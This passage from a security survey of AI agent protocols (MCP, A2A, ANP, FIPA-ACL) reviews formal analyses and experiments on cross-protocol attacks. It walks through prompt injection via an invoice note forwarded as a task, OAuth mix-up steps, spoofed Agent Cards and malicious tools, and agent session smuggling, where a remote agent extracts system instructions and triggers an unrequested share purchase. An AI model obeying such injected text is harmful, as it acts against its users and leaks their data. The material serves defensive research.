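*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, published by Zheng, Zhang and three colleagues in June 2026, fills several of these gaps. It introduces AgentThread, a framework that tests counterexamples from the model checker on the software development kits (SDKs) used to build agents. A small adapter translates each step into an SDK call, and the framework then checks whether the invariant still holds. The study identifies ANP correctly and adds the Agent Client Protocol for code editors.

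The team first examined five protocols separately, applying eleven checks to each: message format, session handling, identity, proof of capabilities, credentials, limits on delegation, content integrity, consent, audit, safe defaults and safe composition. Of the 55 results, 35 were failures, 10 were passes and 10 were not applicable. Software tests confirmed 12 of the failures, although the paper's separate summary of those tests implies a few more. ANP had the strongest built-in protection but failed on consent, audit and credential revocation.

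Whether a protocol passes a check depends on how the team framed the question. For example, A2A passes the check on proof of capabilities, although Lotfi and colleagues found no way in A2A to verify the skills an agent advertises.

When modeling combinations of protocols, the team gave each bridge a fixed list of rights, such as reading a file or sending data over the network, so that they could trace a counterexample to the right that made it possible. For each of the eight combined models, the table shows the security obligations, how many failed, and what the team tested outside the model.

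| Protocols joined | Obligations | Failed | Tests beyond the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | None |
| MCP and MCP | 7 | 5 | 4 on running software |
| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 | None |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 | None |
| A2A and A2A | 4 | 2 | None |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | 1 on running software, 4 by inspecting code |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | None |
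| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | None |
| **Total** | **43** | **30** | **9** |

Excluding the two models that join a protocol to itself, 23 of 32 obligations failed when different protocols were joined. Only one test with running software connected different protocols, and the team supplied the bridge for it. That test confirmed that text injected through an MCP tool could reach a coding agent that runs under the Agent Client Protocol and can write files on the user's machine.

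The paper reports that nine of ten "MCP↔A2A" findings also appeared in the software, but six of the ten are about MCP and four are about A2A, each tested separately. The team replayed none of the seven failures in the combined model, because it had no production bridge to test.

For the tenth finding, the model predicted that MCP would fail a check on safe defaults and session handling, but replaying it on the real SDK showed that the underlying HTTP layer made up for the gap. Nobody knows how many of the untested failures would disappear in the same way.

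Of the 43 obligations, 30 failed and 13 held. Thirty-one of the 43 describe risks, such as hostile text leading to new authority. The other 12 are controls, which check, for instance, that the bridge does not invent a login. If all 12 controls held, then 30 of the 31 risks were reachable, a proportion similar to AgentRFC's 20 of 21. Such a one-sided result suggests that the team was mostly documenting gaps it already expected.

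One of those gaps exists in A2A even without the bridge. The AgentThread team's model of A2A alone produced a counterexample in which an agent passes on more authority than it received, because A2A sets no limit on re-delegation. The team nevertheless describes the growth of authority in the MCP–A2A cascade as appearing only at the boundary. The bridge does let someone with no A2A account try to trigger this excess by writing text on a web page that an MCP tool will read.

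The clearest breach of a written rule also involves a single protocol, MCP. It requires servers to sanitise their tools' output, but all five of the team's test injections passed through the SDK unchanged. The three official reference servers also let through every injection pattern the team tried on them, so they break the rule even if the duty belongs to whoever writes the server and not to the SDK.

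These results, like AgentRFC's, describe older software. The team used the November 2025 specification of MCP and version 0.3.25 of the A2A kit, although A2A 1.0 had come out three months before the paper.

The team recorded who is supposed to provide each protection and whether the SDK enforces it. They found 32 gaps, and in 18 of them the specification assigns the duty but the SDK has no mechanism for carrying it out. Apart from checks on message format and sessions, ANP's identity check was the only security control with both an owner and working enforcement. No protocol was responsible for the bridge, so a researcher who finds a flaw there may have nobody to report it to, because each maintainer can correctly reply that their own part works as specified.

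### A round trip through an older protocol

In *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems*, Mahipal (2026) studied translation among MCP, A2A and FIPA-ACL, a much older protocol. FIPA-ACL is the Agent Communication Language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities that standardized the language's message format in December 2002.

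The CPASA analysis produced 87 formal verdicts, with 44 from ProVerif, 36 from Tamarin and 7 from TLA+. ProVerif and Tamarin are provers for cryptographic protocols and, unlike the TLA+ model checker TLC, can cover an unlimited number of sessions. Seventy-seven properties held and ten did not. The main finding is that a request translated from MCP into FIPA-ACL and back into MCP loses its OAuth credentials. Mahipal calls this a cross-protocol replay vulnerability and concludes that no gateway can repair it, because the translation has already destroyed the credentials.

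That conclusion is correct for a gateway with no memory. Let T be the translation into FIPA-ACL, and let m₁ and m₂ be two MCP requests that differ only in their tokens. T drops the token, so T(m₁) = T(m₂), and nothing that sees only the translated message can work out which token to restore. But a gateway can also consult what it stored before translating:

1. The client sends the gateway an MCP request with a token meant for the gateway.
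2. The gateway checks the token, generates a random conversation identifier, and stores the employee's identity and permissions under it.
3. The gateway sends the task to the FIPA-ACL agents with the identifier but without the token.
4. An agent's message comes back with the same identifier. The gateway looks up the stored entry and calls the second MCP server with a token issued for that server.

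The older standard, FIPA (2002), has what this requires. It defines a conversation identifier that must be globally unique and that replies should repeat. It also permits custom fields, which could carry a signed statement of what the employee approved. Step 4 needs a second token because Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* rejects passing the first one along.

The gateway can restore the credential, but it is harder to be sure that the right party is using it. A FIPA-ACL message has no field for proof of identity, and its optional sender field contains only a name. FIPA suggests making identifiers unique by adding a running number to the sender's name, but an attacker could guess such an identifier. Anyone who can send a message with an identifier that is still in use could then get the gateway to attach the employee's authority to that message.

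*OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications*, by Parecki, De Ryck and Waite, describes a similar problem on the web. If a separate component adds tokens to a web application's requests, an attacker who runs code inside the application will have tokens added to their requests too. A gateway that reattaches credentials would have to authenticate the FIPA-ACL agents by some other means, such as certificates on the connection, and compare each returning request with what the employee approved. Mahipal has identified a weakness in FIPA-ACL, but the claim that engineering cannot repair it is too strong.

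How much the finding matters in practice depends on how many systems make this round trip. Mahipal lists FIPA-ACL among three protocols that now dominate multi-agent AI, but *Coral Protocol* (2025), a proposal for connecting agents, concludes that it never became widespread among agents built on language models. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) calls the FIPA standards a failed attempt at standardisation. According to *LAP* (2026), a proposal for connecting agents to laboratory instruments, FIPA-ACL's formal semantics proved impractical in production, where systems routinely combine A2A and MCP. None of these works counts deployments, and some older industrial systems may still need such a bridge. The round trip has little relevance to the A2A and MCP pairing that developers actually use, though, because A2A can carry OAuth credentials.

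A companion paper by the same author, *Protocol Translation Vulnerabilities in LLM Agent Communication Stacks* (2026), covers similar ground and reports that all 16 of its security properties held. This need not contradict the ten violations, because a proof applies only to the property being checked. For the same reason, the difference between CPASA's 10 failures in 87 and AgentRFC's 20 in 21 reflects the choice of properties more than the safety of the protocols.

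### From models to running systems

All three studies find the weak point where one protocol's messages are converted into another's, and all three report that existing rules or frameworks do not cover it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because AgentThread extends AgentRFC's approach and has the same lead authors, and Mahipal's main finding concerns a protocol that neither of the others examined. Lotfi and colleagues analysed A2A alone and left its combination with MCP to future work.

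*Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes an open-source gateway that carries both MCP and A2A traffic and has public tests. Researchers could model this gateway formally to see whether a counterexample is still possible with the checks its developers have already written.

The language model inside the bridge is harder to analyze formally. A model checker treats an agent reading hostile text and then delegating too much as either possible or impossible, so it can't distinguish an AI model that does this often from one that almost never does.

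Mahapatra (2026), in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, measured how large such differences can be. In each trial, an AI model received a customer record over MCP and chose whether to send a message to a remote A2A agent or stop. Its instructions forbade sending sensitive content without authorisation. The records came in three versions: one with a first line marking the record as confidential, one with a first line marking it as public and fine to share, and one without that line. Mahapatra counted the messages that copied any of six values from the record, such as a name or an account number.

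| AI model | Marked confidential | No label | Marked public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Sharing a record marked as public is not necessarily a mistake, but the label was only text inside the record, so anyone able to edit the record could have added it. A formal model would produce the same result for all four AI models, that the data can cross from MCP to A2A. The trials used ten invented records and simulated versions of both protocols. They counted only exact copies, so a count of zero doesn't rule out that an AI model shared the data in paraphrased form.

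An earlier experiment by Mahapatra came closer to testing the cascade, but in the opposite direction. A remote A2A agent falsely claimed that someone had already approved an action, and the AI model could then call a local tool. Across 319 trials, about half of which included the false claim, no model requested a tool that would change anything. Mahapatra does not count this as resistance to the attack, because the task may have given the models too little reason to use such a tool.

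## Confusion over which tool, agent or issuer is answering

In Mahapatra's trials, the false claim of approval came from the agent the assistant meant to contact. In identity confusion, the receiver can unknowingly accept a message from a real party other than the intended one, because the name it checks is not bound to a single provider.

Let P(n) be the set of parties that could present the name n and pass the receiver's check. The check identifies the sender only if P(n) has exactly one member. If P(n) contains both the intended party and a stranger, the receiver may accept the stranger's answer even though the check worked as designed.

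Stolen credentials and spoofing lead to the same mistake in different ways. A thief who copies a payment company's private key defeats a binding that did exist. A spoofer forges something, such as a signature, that a proper check would expose. Identity confusion requires neither theft nor forgery, just as a bank clerk can pay the wrong John Smith after checking a genuine passport.

### Two servers with the same payment tool

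The one experiment by Anbiaee and colleagues tested this weakness in MCP. The team connected a client to two servers that offered a payment tool under the same name. One server represented a bank-approved payment company. The other belonged to the attacker, and its tool returned convincing approvals with a marker showing which server had run. Every trial used the same request, to pay a merchant through the official, bank-approved tool. A trial counted as a violation if the client called the attacker's tool while the genuine server was available.

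The client collected the tool lists from both servers and chose between the two tools by a fixed rule. The team ran 100 trials under each of seven conditions.

| How the client chose | Condition | Violations in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| First match in a fixed list of servers | Genuine server listed first | 0 |
| | Attacker's server listed first | 100 |
| First match in a directory of server files | File names put the genuine server first | 0 |
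| | File names put the attacker's server first | 100 |
| Best match between the request and the tool's description | Genuine description has the words that suggest trust | 0 |
| | Attacker's description has them | 100 |
| Best match, with a random choice between equals | Attacker has copied the genuine description | 52 |

The first six results are deterministic. A script chose the tool, with no language model involved, so one trial of each condition would have been as informative as 100. The seventh result is close to what a coin toss would give, which is 50 violations on average with a standard deviation of 5. If the attacker ran k identical copies instead of one, a random choice would be wrong with probability k/(k + 1).

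These numbers don't estimate how often real agents call the wrong server. The team concludes that the fault lies in the missing link between tool and provider rather than in any one selection rule, and the results support that. Each rule failed under some arrangement of names, order or descriptions, and MCP had no requirement that would have caught the error. The July 2026 revision still doesn't require tool descriptions to be signed.

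The experiment covered only MCP. Anbiaee and colleagues say the scenario does not apply directly to A2A, ANP or Agora, which mainly connect agents with each other.

Real language models can choose a malicious tool more than half the time when an attacker writes its description to appeal to them. In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) added malicious tools to a benchmark with 70 MCP servers and 527 tools, and used an automated procedure to tune each malicious tool's name and description. GLM-4.6, the model used for the tuning, called the malicious tool in 93.6% of runs on average, and four other models did so in 63.6%. This experiment also stayed within MCP, but it measured how models choose between tools based on their descriptions. The models were not mistaken about who provided a particular tool, because no malicious tool shared a name with a genuine one.

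### One firm with three identities

Suppose the firm that reviews suppliers has an MCP server where customers upload documents, an A2A agent that accepts review tasks, and an ANP listing through which new customers find it. The MCP server has a web address and a name that its operator chose. The A2A agent has an Agent Card, which may be signed. The ANP listing has a decentralized identifier (DID). Each identity can pass its own protocol's checks, but no protocol requires the firm to prove that all three belong to it.

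The assistant, as the bridge, has to work this out. It finds the firm's DID through an ANP search, fetches an Agent Card with the same company name, and learns from a tool list that an MCP server of that name accepts documents. If it has only names and descriptions to compare, it is comparing text that anyone can copy. It can go wrong in two ways:

- **It treats two parties as one.** The employee has approved the firm behind the DID. The assistant uploads the supplier's documents to an attacker's MCP server that uses the firm's name.
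- **It treats one party as two.** The employee wants two independent reviews. The assistant obtains one through ANP and one through A2A, and both come from the same firm.

The assistant can check whether the card and the MCP server are on the same web domain, which can help. But companies often rent space on shared platforms, and a DID need not contain a domain name.

A DID and an MCP server are reliably linked only if each lists the other. An MCP server's address in the DID's document shows only that the DID's owner put it there. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on OAuth that exploits this kind of one-way claim. A dishonest authorization server lists an honest server's address as its own. Under certain conditions, a client that uses the same key and client name with both servers will address a signed proof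 of identity to the honest server but send it to the dishonest one. The attacker can then log in to the honest server as the client.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) calls the wider problem "cross-protocol confusion" and lists it as TV23, the last of its 23 threats. It arises when an agent bridges MCP and another protocol, such as A2A, and an attacker exploits differences in how the two handle trust, authentication or descriptions of capabilities. The definition covers mistaken identity, but it is broad enough to also include many downgrade and relay attacks.

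TV23 is a taxonomy entry that Acharya and Gupta support with a survey of the protocols, not with an incident or a test. None of the three MCP security benchmarks they compared covers TV23, though one fully covers tools that imitate a genuine tool's name and servers that impersonate a trusted one.

### Picking out the genuine Agent Card

The closest published test covers A2A and ANP separately, with no bridge between them. In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) showed language models a genuine Agent Card among altered copies and asked them to pick one. Each copy differed from the original in a single detail, such as a version number or a letter replaced by a Cyrillic lookalike. The attack succeeded if the model picked an altered copy.

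Averaged over the models tested, the attack succeeded in 82.0% of trials with travel agents, 81.6% with healthcare agents and 82.8% with finance agents. Grok 4 was the most resistant model. The same test on ANP's agent descriptions had a 98% success rate, which is consistent with the earlier warning by Anbiaee and colleagues about impostors in ANP's open discovery.

Guessing would have done about as badly. According to the paper, the models chose among ten altered cards and one genuine one, so a random choice fails 10 times in 11. A smaller test varied the number of copies:

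| Altered copies | Attack succeeded | A random choice would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 (main A2A test) | about 82% | 91% |

Oddly, the attack did worse with ten copies than with seven. In a separate ranking test, also with ten copies, an altered card came first 99% of the time. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the models clearly could not pick out the genuine card reliably.

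The models had little information on which to base their choice. The basic prompt asked for a card that could do the job and did not name a provider. A stricter prompt told the model to verify the publisher's signature, but the card template had no signature field.

Most of the altered cards would also have done less harm than the word "spoofing" suggests. The paper prints instructions for nine kinds of alteration, and only one changes the agent's address. A client that picked a card altered in any of the other eight ways would still have sent its task to the genuine agent. The test therefore shows that a model cannot establish identity from the cards' self-descriptions, but not that four tasks in five would reach an attacker.

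### A code from the wrong login service

MCP and A2A can both use OAuth, so an assistant with many tools may use many authorization servers. In a mix-up attack, a dishonest authorization server tricks the client into sending it a code that an honest one issued. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, in *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification*, trace the attack to OAuth's original design, in which the reply returned through the user's browser does not identify its issuer. A client becomes vulnerable to this attack when it adds a second authorization server.

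Würtele and colleagues describe the steps for services, including AI agents, that connect to many tools. Suppose the employee has already allowed the assistant to read the invoice database, and now connects it to a currency converter that an attacker runs.

1. The assistant records that this login belongs to the attacker's authorization server and sends the employee's browser there.
2. The attacker's server immediately redirects the browser to the invoice database's authorization server, with a request that looks like the assistant's own. It includes the random value that the assistant uses to match replies to requests.
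3. The honest server knows that the employee has approved the assistant before, so it may not ask again. It sends the browser back to the assistant with a code.
4. The random value matches. The assistant's record says that the attacker's server is at the other end, so the assistant sends the code there to trade it for a token.
5. The attacker now has a genuine code for the invoice database. Depending on how the assistant is registered, the attacker either trades the code for a token directly or feeds it into a new connection, which links the attacker's own account with the assistant to the employee's invoices.

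The secret that an MCP client generates at the start of a login doesn't stop the attack. In step 2 the attacker can copy the fingerprint of that secret into the new request, and in step 4 the assistant sends the secret itself along with the code.

### The issuer check and its gaps

To prevent the mix-up, Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett define a parameter called iss, in which the authorization server sends its identifier. The client compares it, character by character, with the issuer it recorded at the start, and sends the code only if the two match. In step 4, the assistant would find the invoice database's issuer where it expected the attacker's, and stop.

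The issuer identifier resembles the tag that kept Bob from answering the wrong protocol, except that nobody encrypts or signs it. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett explain that it needs no such protection because an attacker who could alter the reply would already have the authorization code inside it. The check requires every authorization server to have a different identifier.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) lists mix-up attacks as a threat. Since the July revision, clients MUST check the iss (issuer) value whenever a response includes one, but authorization servers only SHOULD send it. If the value is missing, the client rejects the response if the server it recorded has advertised support for iss, and otherwise proceeds.

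During an attack, however, the recorded server belongs to the attacker, who has no reason to advertise the feature. A client that follows all of MCP's rules is therefore protected only if the honest server sends iss.

*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026), the proposal behind the rule, explains that this compromise was made because not every authorization server sends the parameter yet. A later version of MCP may make the parameter compulsory. WorkOS, a login software vendor, says many client libraries still don't perform the check by default. It also points out that the check covers only browser-based logins. When a service trades one token for another directly, as a bridge might, there is no authorization response to check.

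The check can also fail to separate two tools that share an issuer. *Updating the Security BCP*, by Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, gives the example of two Dropbox integrations and proposes giving each tool its own return address and checking that the tool that finishes a login is the one that started it. Lauber considered a separate return address for each issuer and rejected it for MCP. Under the registration method that MCP recommends, a client publishes a fixed document, which cannot list an address for every issuer the client might meet.

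The two positions are compatible in most cases. Würtele and colleagues accept the issuer check as a substitute if, among other conditions, the client uses the issuer's identifier to look up the server's other addresses. MCP's rules for finding authorization servers lead clients to do this. A client that copies the addresses into its settings once and then ignores the issuer remains vulnerable.

MCP's rule does not cover A2A, whose clients obtain credentials outside the protocol. An attacker could therefore attempt a mix-up attack across the two protocols. The attacker publishes an Agent Card that points to the attacker's own authorization server. The assistant begins the login with its A2A software, which does not check the issuer, and the attacker redirects the browser to the authorization server for the MCP invoice database. If the assistant uses the same return address for both protocols,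 it may send the resulting authorization code to the attacker. This attack is inferred from the two protocols' rules, and it would fail if the assistant applied the issuer check to every login.

### Signed cards and provider-bound tool names

In A2ASecBench, all nine kinds of altered Agent Card would have failed if the clients had accepted only cards signed by a publisher they already knew, because changing a signed card invalidates its signature. An optional signature doesn't help if the attacker can remove it and the client accepts the unsigned card.

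A valid signature proves only that the holder of a particular key approved this exact text. It does not link the card to an MCP server or a DID unless the card and that server or DID name each other.

A signed card can also be untrue. In A2ASecBench, Li, Chu and colleagues gave one agent a genuine, harmless-looking card that did not mention the agent's hidden behaviour. A signature on that card would still have been valid. The rest of the system failed to notice the behaviour in every trial, even though the prompt printed in the paper instructs the agent to inflate its numbers and label its output as fabricated. Scores on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

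For tools, Anbiaee and colleagues propose making the provider part of the tool's identity and backing it with a certificate or signature, which they leave to future work. The client would then look for a particular company's payment tool, and an attacker's tool would have a different identity even with the same name and description. Acharya and Gupta list several existing proposals for signing tool definitions, but they estimate that no single defence covers more than 34% of their 23 threats.

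A client can get part of the benefit without a new standard. It knows which address it connected to, or which program it started, so it can label each tool with its server and tell the two payment tools apart. But if the assistant recommends the tool to a payment agent over A2A, the label becomes ordinary text that the payment agent can't verify. With a signed description that named the provider, the payment agent could check the signature.

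Neither method controls which provider the model chooses. The malicious tools in the A2M experiment had their own names, so a model could have known whose tool it was calling and still have preferred it for its description. For its most sensitive tools, a company can make this choice itself, for example by setting the client to accept payment tools from only one provider. This is practical with a short list of known suppliers, but much less so in the open search for unfamiliar agents that ANP was built for.

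## Confusion between data and instructions across protocols

Even an invoice from a genuine, carefully chosen supplier can contain a sentence that reads like an order, and a language model may obey it. This is called prompt injection, and it can happen with only one protocol in use. When an agent bridges two protocols, the sentence can also gain authority, because the agent receives it as data over one protocol and forwards it over the other as a task, to a recipient that trusts the agent.

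### From tool result to task

Suppose the company also runs a records agent, which keeps suppliers' bank details and accepts tasks from the assistant over A2A. An attacker submits an invoice with a note telling the reader to change a supplier's account number.

1. The employee asks the assistant to summarise the week's invoices. The MCP server returns the records, including the note, and the assistant's software marks them as tool output.
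2. The model treats the note as part of its job. It writes an A2A message asking the records agent to change the account number.
3. The records agent authenticates the assistant, sees a well-formed task from a client it deals with every day, and makes the change.

The login would have stopped the attacker if they had contacted the records agent directly. A filter that searches for the attacker's wording might also miss the request, because the assistant has rephrased it. The same cascade from tool output to delegation occurred in Zheng and Zhang's AgentRFC model.

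The gain in trust can be written down. Let t(x) be how far the records agent should trust a source x. If the assistant wrote message m after reading x₁, …, xₙ, a cautious receiver would use

t(m) = min(t(x₁), …, t(xₙ))

because any of those texts could have shaped the message. But A2A authenticates only the immediate sender, so the records agent is likely to use t(assistant) instead. The difference between the two values is the trust that the note gained by crossing. The cautious rule is expensive, though. Once the assistant has read a single web page, everything it sends counts as no more trustworthy than that page.

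The receiving agent's software can make confusion between data and instructions worse. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, recorded what several agent programs passed to their language models when a message arrived over A2A. OpenClaw labelled the sender "user" and the message a user request. Hermes labelled it a message from a remote agent and added a warning to treat it as untrusted. Both received the same kind of A2A message, so the difference came from the software, not the protocol.

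A similar promotion can happen without a second protocol. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen et al., 2026), cited by Han, showed that agent software can relabel text from a tool as an instruction from the user or the system when it reassembles a model's input.

### Protocol pivoting

Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, gave the cross-protocol version of this problem a name, protocol pivoting. News reports call the same researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and its six months ran out on 3 December 2026. It describes four steps:

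1. Hostile text enters content that an agent reads over MCP.
2. The text causes the agent to call an MCP tool against an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

Syed argues that defences designed for one protocol at a time do not address this movement, and leaves it for further analysis. The draft reports no test of the four steps, only tests of a scanner for flaws in individual MCP servers. Syed ran the scanner on purpose-built examples, not on servers in use. The draft also wrongly states that MCP has no binding security requirements. The version in force at the time already required servers to sanitise their tools' output, for example.

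Protocol pivoting reached the news in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations had repaired MCP servers after hearing from Syed. The flaw in each case was server-side request forgery (SSRF), which lets an attacker make a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. The server may sit inside a company's network and so reach systems that the attacker can't. These MCP servers took an address from an agent and did not check where it led.

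- **Google.** The web client in MCP Toolbox for Databases had no restrictive policy on redirects and did not check the numerical address it was connecting to. The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, has a severity of 8.0 out of 10 and affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges, as well as a guard against domain names that change their destination after a check.
- **JPMorgan Chase.** A server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched pages. One accepted only approved domains, and the other fetched any address. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched the caller's address at all.
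- **Weaviate.** The database company restricted the addresses in its Google module to Google's own services.
- **DINUM.** The French government's digital directorate repaired the MCP server for the national open-data platform, which had fetched addresses that other parties supplied.
- **Tangerang.** The Indonesian city's government fixed the same type of flaw.

Google's public advisory confirms the first case and credits Syed. Much of the detail about the other cases comes from Syed's own account, which also lists unresolved findings in five US federal servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims.

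None of these cases demonstrates protocol pivoting. As Stanciuc describes them, each flaw lies within a single MCP server, and the fix is a check in that server's code. They support step 2 of the draft but provide no evidence about steps 3 and 4. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), a Russian news report, however, says Syed demonstrated attacks in which hostile instructions pass from agent to agent, on systems connected with these organisations. But the technical detail it gives for Google is the same unchecked redirect, with no second agent or protocol. The report also adds a case at the security company Rapid7, with a severity of only 2.7.

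Syed predicted in May that if the problem was structural, teams with no shared code or owner would all make the same mistake. They did, but SSRF was a common flaw in web software long before MCP, so the prediction would probably have come true even if protocols never interacted. One researcher was also looking specifically for this flaw, and the reports don't give the number of servers without it.

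### A new class of attack, or prompt injection?

Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers protocol pivoting essentially a form of prompt injection, according to iXBT. The draft's four steps support this view because they all depend on a model obeying text that it should treat only as data. An assistant that never did so would not make the tool call or delegate the task, however many protocols it used.

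The argument for a separate class is that the agent that does the damage may never see the hostile text. It receives only a reasonable request from a known client, so a filter for injected text has little to detect. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, similarly distinguishes prompt injection, which exploits confusion inside a model's context, from multi-agent attacks, which spread through communication and delegation. According to PECB Insights, the security organisation OWASP also lists the two risks separately, with one category for poisoned memory and context and another for insecure communication between agents.

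The dispute affects where a company puts its defences. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) separates semantic attacks, which depend on how a model interprets text, from structural flaws in a protocol. Stronger models make semantic attacks much less successful but have no effect on structural flaws. If pivoting is only prompt injection, the company can wait for a better model in the assistant. Otherwise, it also needs a check at the records agent.

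If a model never obeyed instructions hidden in data, the note in the invoice would do no harm. The SSRF flaws would remain, because anyone with permission to call the tool could still supply a bad address. The earlier payment of 1,800 euros would also still happen, because it needed no hidden instruction.

Defences against prompt injection seem to do much worse against false data. FPT IS's *Agent Data Injection*, a vendor's summary of a July 2026 paper by Choi, Kim and colleagues, reports that defences which blocked nearly all ordinary injections let through about half of the attacks that used false data.

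Data can even become an instruction without passing through a model. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes flaws in three companies' software for running agents. Normally, this software carries out tool calls that a model produces. The vulnerable software accepted data formatted as a tool call without checking that it came from a model. In several cases the model never ran, so safeguards in the model or its prompt could not have helped. The attacks needed different kinds of access, and none crossed a protocol boundary. The companies have released fixes, but a comparable attack path remained in Amazon's open-source code in August.

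Vervier is right about the cause of the attack in Syed's draft, and the field cases don't establish a new class of attack. But calling the attack prompt injection can suggest that the whole remedy belongs in the assistant. If another company runs the records agent, that company can't inspect the assistant's model or insist on an upgrade, so it can only limit what a deceived assistant can do.

### What four models passed on

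Mahapatra's trials with labelled customer records provide the best measurements of text passing from MCP to A2A. Three of the four models in those trials shared more when a record was marked public.

The design makes the label a plausible explanation for the difference. Mahapatra ran three versions of each of the ten records (confidential, unlabelled and public) four times on each model, for a total of 480 trials. The six values that counted as sensitive were byte-for-byte identical across the three versions. Mahapatra fixed the analysis plan before the trials began.

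Each model made two decisions, whether to send the outside agent a message and what to put in it. Each entry in the table covers 40 trials:

| AI model | Marked confidential | No label | Marked public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 sent, 1 with values | 5 sent, 5 with values | 37 sent, 37 with values |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38 sent, 0 with values | 36 sent, 0 with values | 39 sent, 10 with values |
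| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 sent, 0 with values | 12 sent, 0 with values | 14 sent, 5 with values |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21 sent, 0 with values | 20 sent, 0 with values | 25 sent, 0 with values |

Claude Sonnet 5 rarely contacted the other agent unless the record was marked public, but every message it sent contained at least one of the values. Luna nearly always sent a message and usually left the values out. To prevent leaks, a company could therefore control when Claude contacts outsiders, but it would have to check each message Luna sends.

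Claude passed on more with a public label than with no label in all ten records, Luna in seven and Sol in four. The effect of the confidential label is harder to assess because three of the models passed on nothing even without a label, and a warning could not reduce that further. The trials therefore don't show that such warnings are useless.

Sharing a record marked public would be a failure if someone without the authority to release the record had added the label. If the company's own staff had added it, refusing to share would have been the mistake. The trials can't separate these cases. A follow-up could put the same words in a field that customers can edit and see whether the models still relied on them.

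The models did not treat the public label as permission to send everything. Each record also contained a credential, which only one message in the study, from Sol, included. Claude copied an average of about three of the other five values into each message.

The trials cross a protocol boundary, but they don't show that the boundary affected the results. Mahapatra included no comparison in which the model could send the same record by email or to another MCP tool, so the results may reflect how these models treat labels in general.

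### Zero requests in 319 trials

In Mahapatra's earlier experiment on false claims of approval, no model requested a state-changing tool, but this is weak evidence that models resist such claims. Only 159 of the 319 trials included the false claim, and those trials were not independent. Even if they had been, zero requests would be compatible with a true rate of almost 2%.

A larger problem is that Mahapatra had no positive control, a test in which the models should use such a tool and do. Without one, nobody can tell whether the models rejected the false claim or would not have used the tool anyway. The models' instructions also included a warning, which many deployed agents may lack, that approval claims in remote messages are untrusted.

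The remote text did change what some models did. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped without acting in 95% of the trials with an honest message, but in only 25% of those with the false claim. In the rest, it called a read-only tool. These calls were harmless here, but they show that an outside agent's message could influence which local tools the model used.

### Instructions in the middle of a task

An agent that delegates a task has to read the reply. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, demonstrated an attack that exploits this, which it called agent session smuggling. A2A lets a remote agent ask for more information before it finishes a task. A malicious agent can use these extra turns to send instructions and then deliver the expected result, so that the user notices nothing.

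Unit 42 built a financial assistant that asked a malicious research assistant for news about the AI market. In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its system instructions, its list of tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In the second, the research assistant sent additional requirements along with the news, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for. A developer screen displayed the extra exchanges, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the final answer.

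Unit 42 showed that the attack can work but gave no success rate, and it had not seen the attack used against real systems. It also emphasises that the attack does not exploit a vulnerability in A2A, since it would work over any protocol that supports an extended conversation. The tool that bought the shares belonged to the financial assistant and is not described as an MCP tool, so the demonstrations involve only one agent protocol.

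Unit 42 argues that MCP is less exposed because its servers typically handle each call separately and don't use AI models. The July 2026 revision complicates this comparison. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri explain in *The New MCP Specification* that the revision removes sessions and unsolicited prompts from the protocol but leaves applications to manage their own state. The revision also supports requests that take several round trips. The operator of an MCP server could therefore keep a record of an exchange and put a language model behind the server, making it behave much like a remote agent.

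A study that Kim, Park and colleagues presented at INFOCOM 2026 appears to cross the boundary between protocols, since it combines messages between agents with tool calls over MCP. According to Han, they showed that an outside agent can induce an internal MCP tool to perform sensitive operations without violating either protocol or gaining new privileges, which makes the agent in the middle a confused deputy.

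Mahapatra tried to produce the same kind of effect, with an A2A message triggering a local tool call, but saw no state-changing requests. The two results are compatible because one success shows that such an attack is possible, even if attempts under other conditions fail. Han gives no success rate for the INFOCOM attack, so the result can't be used to estimate how often real agents would be vulnerable.

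### Labels on untrusted text

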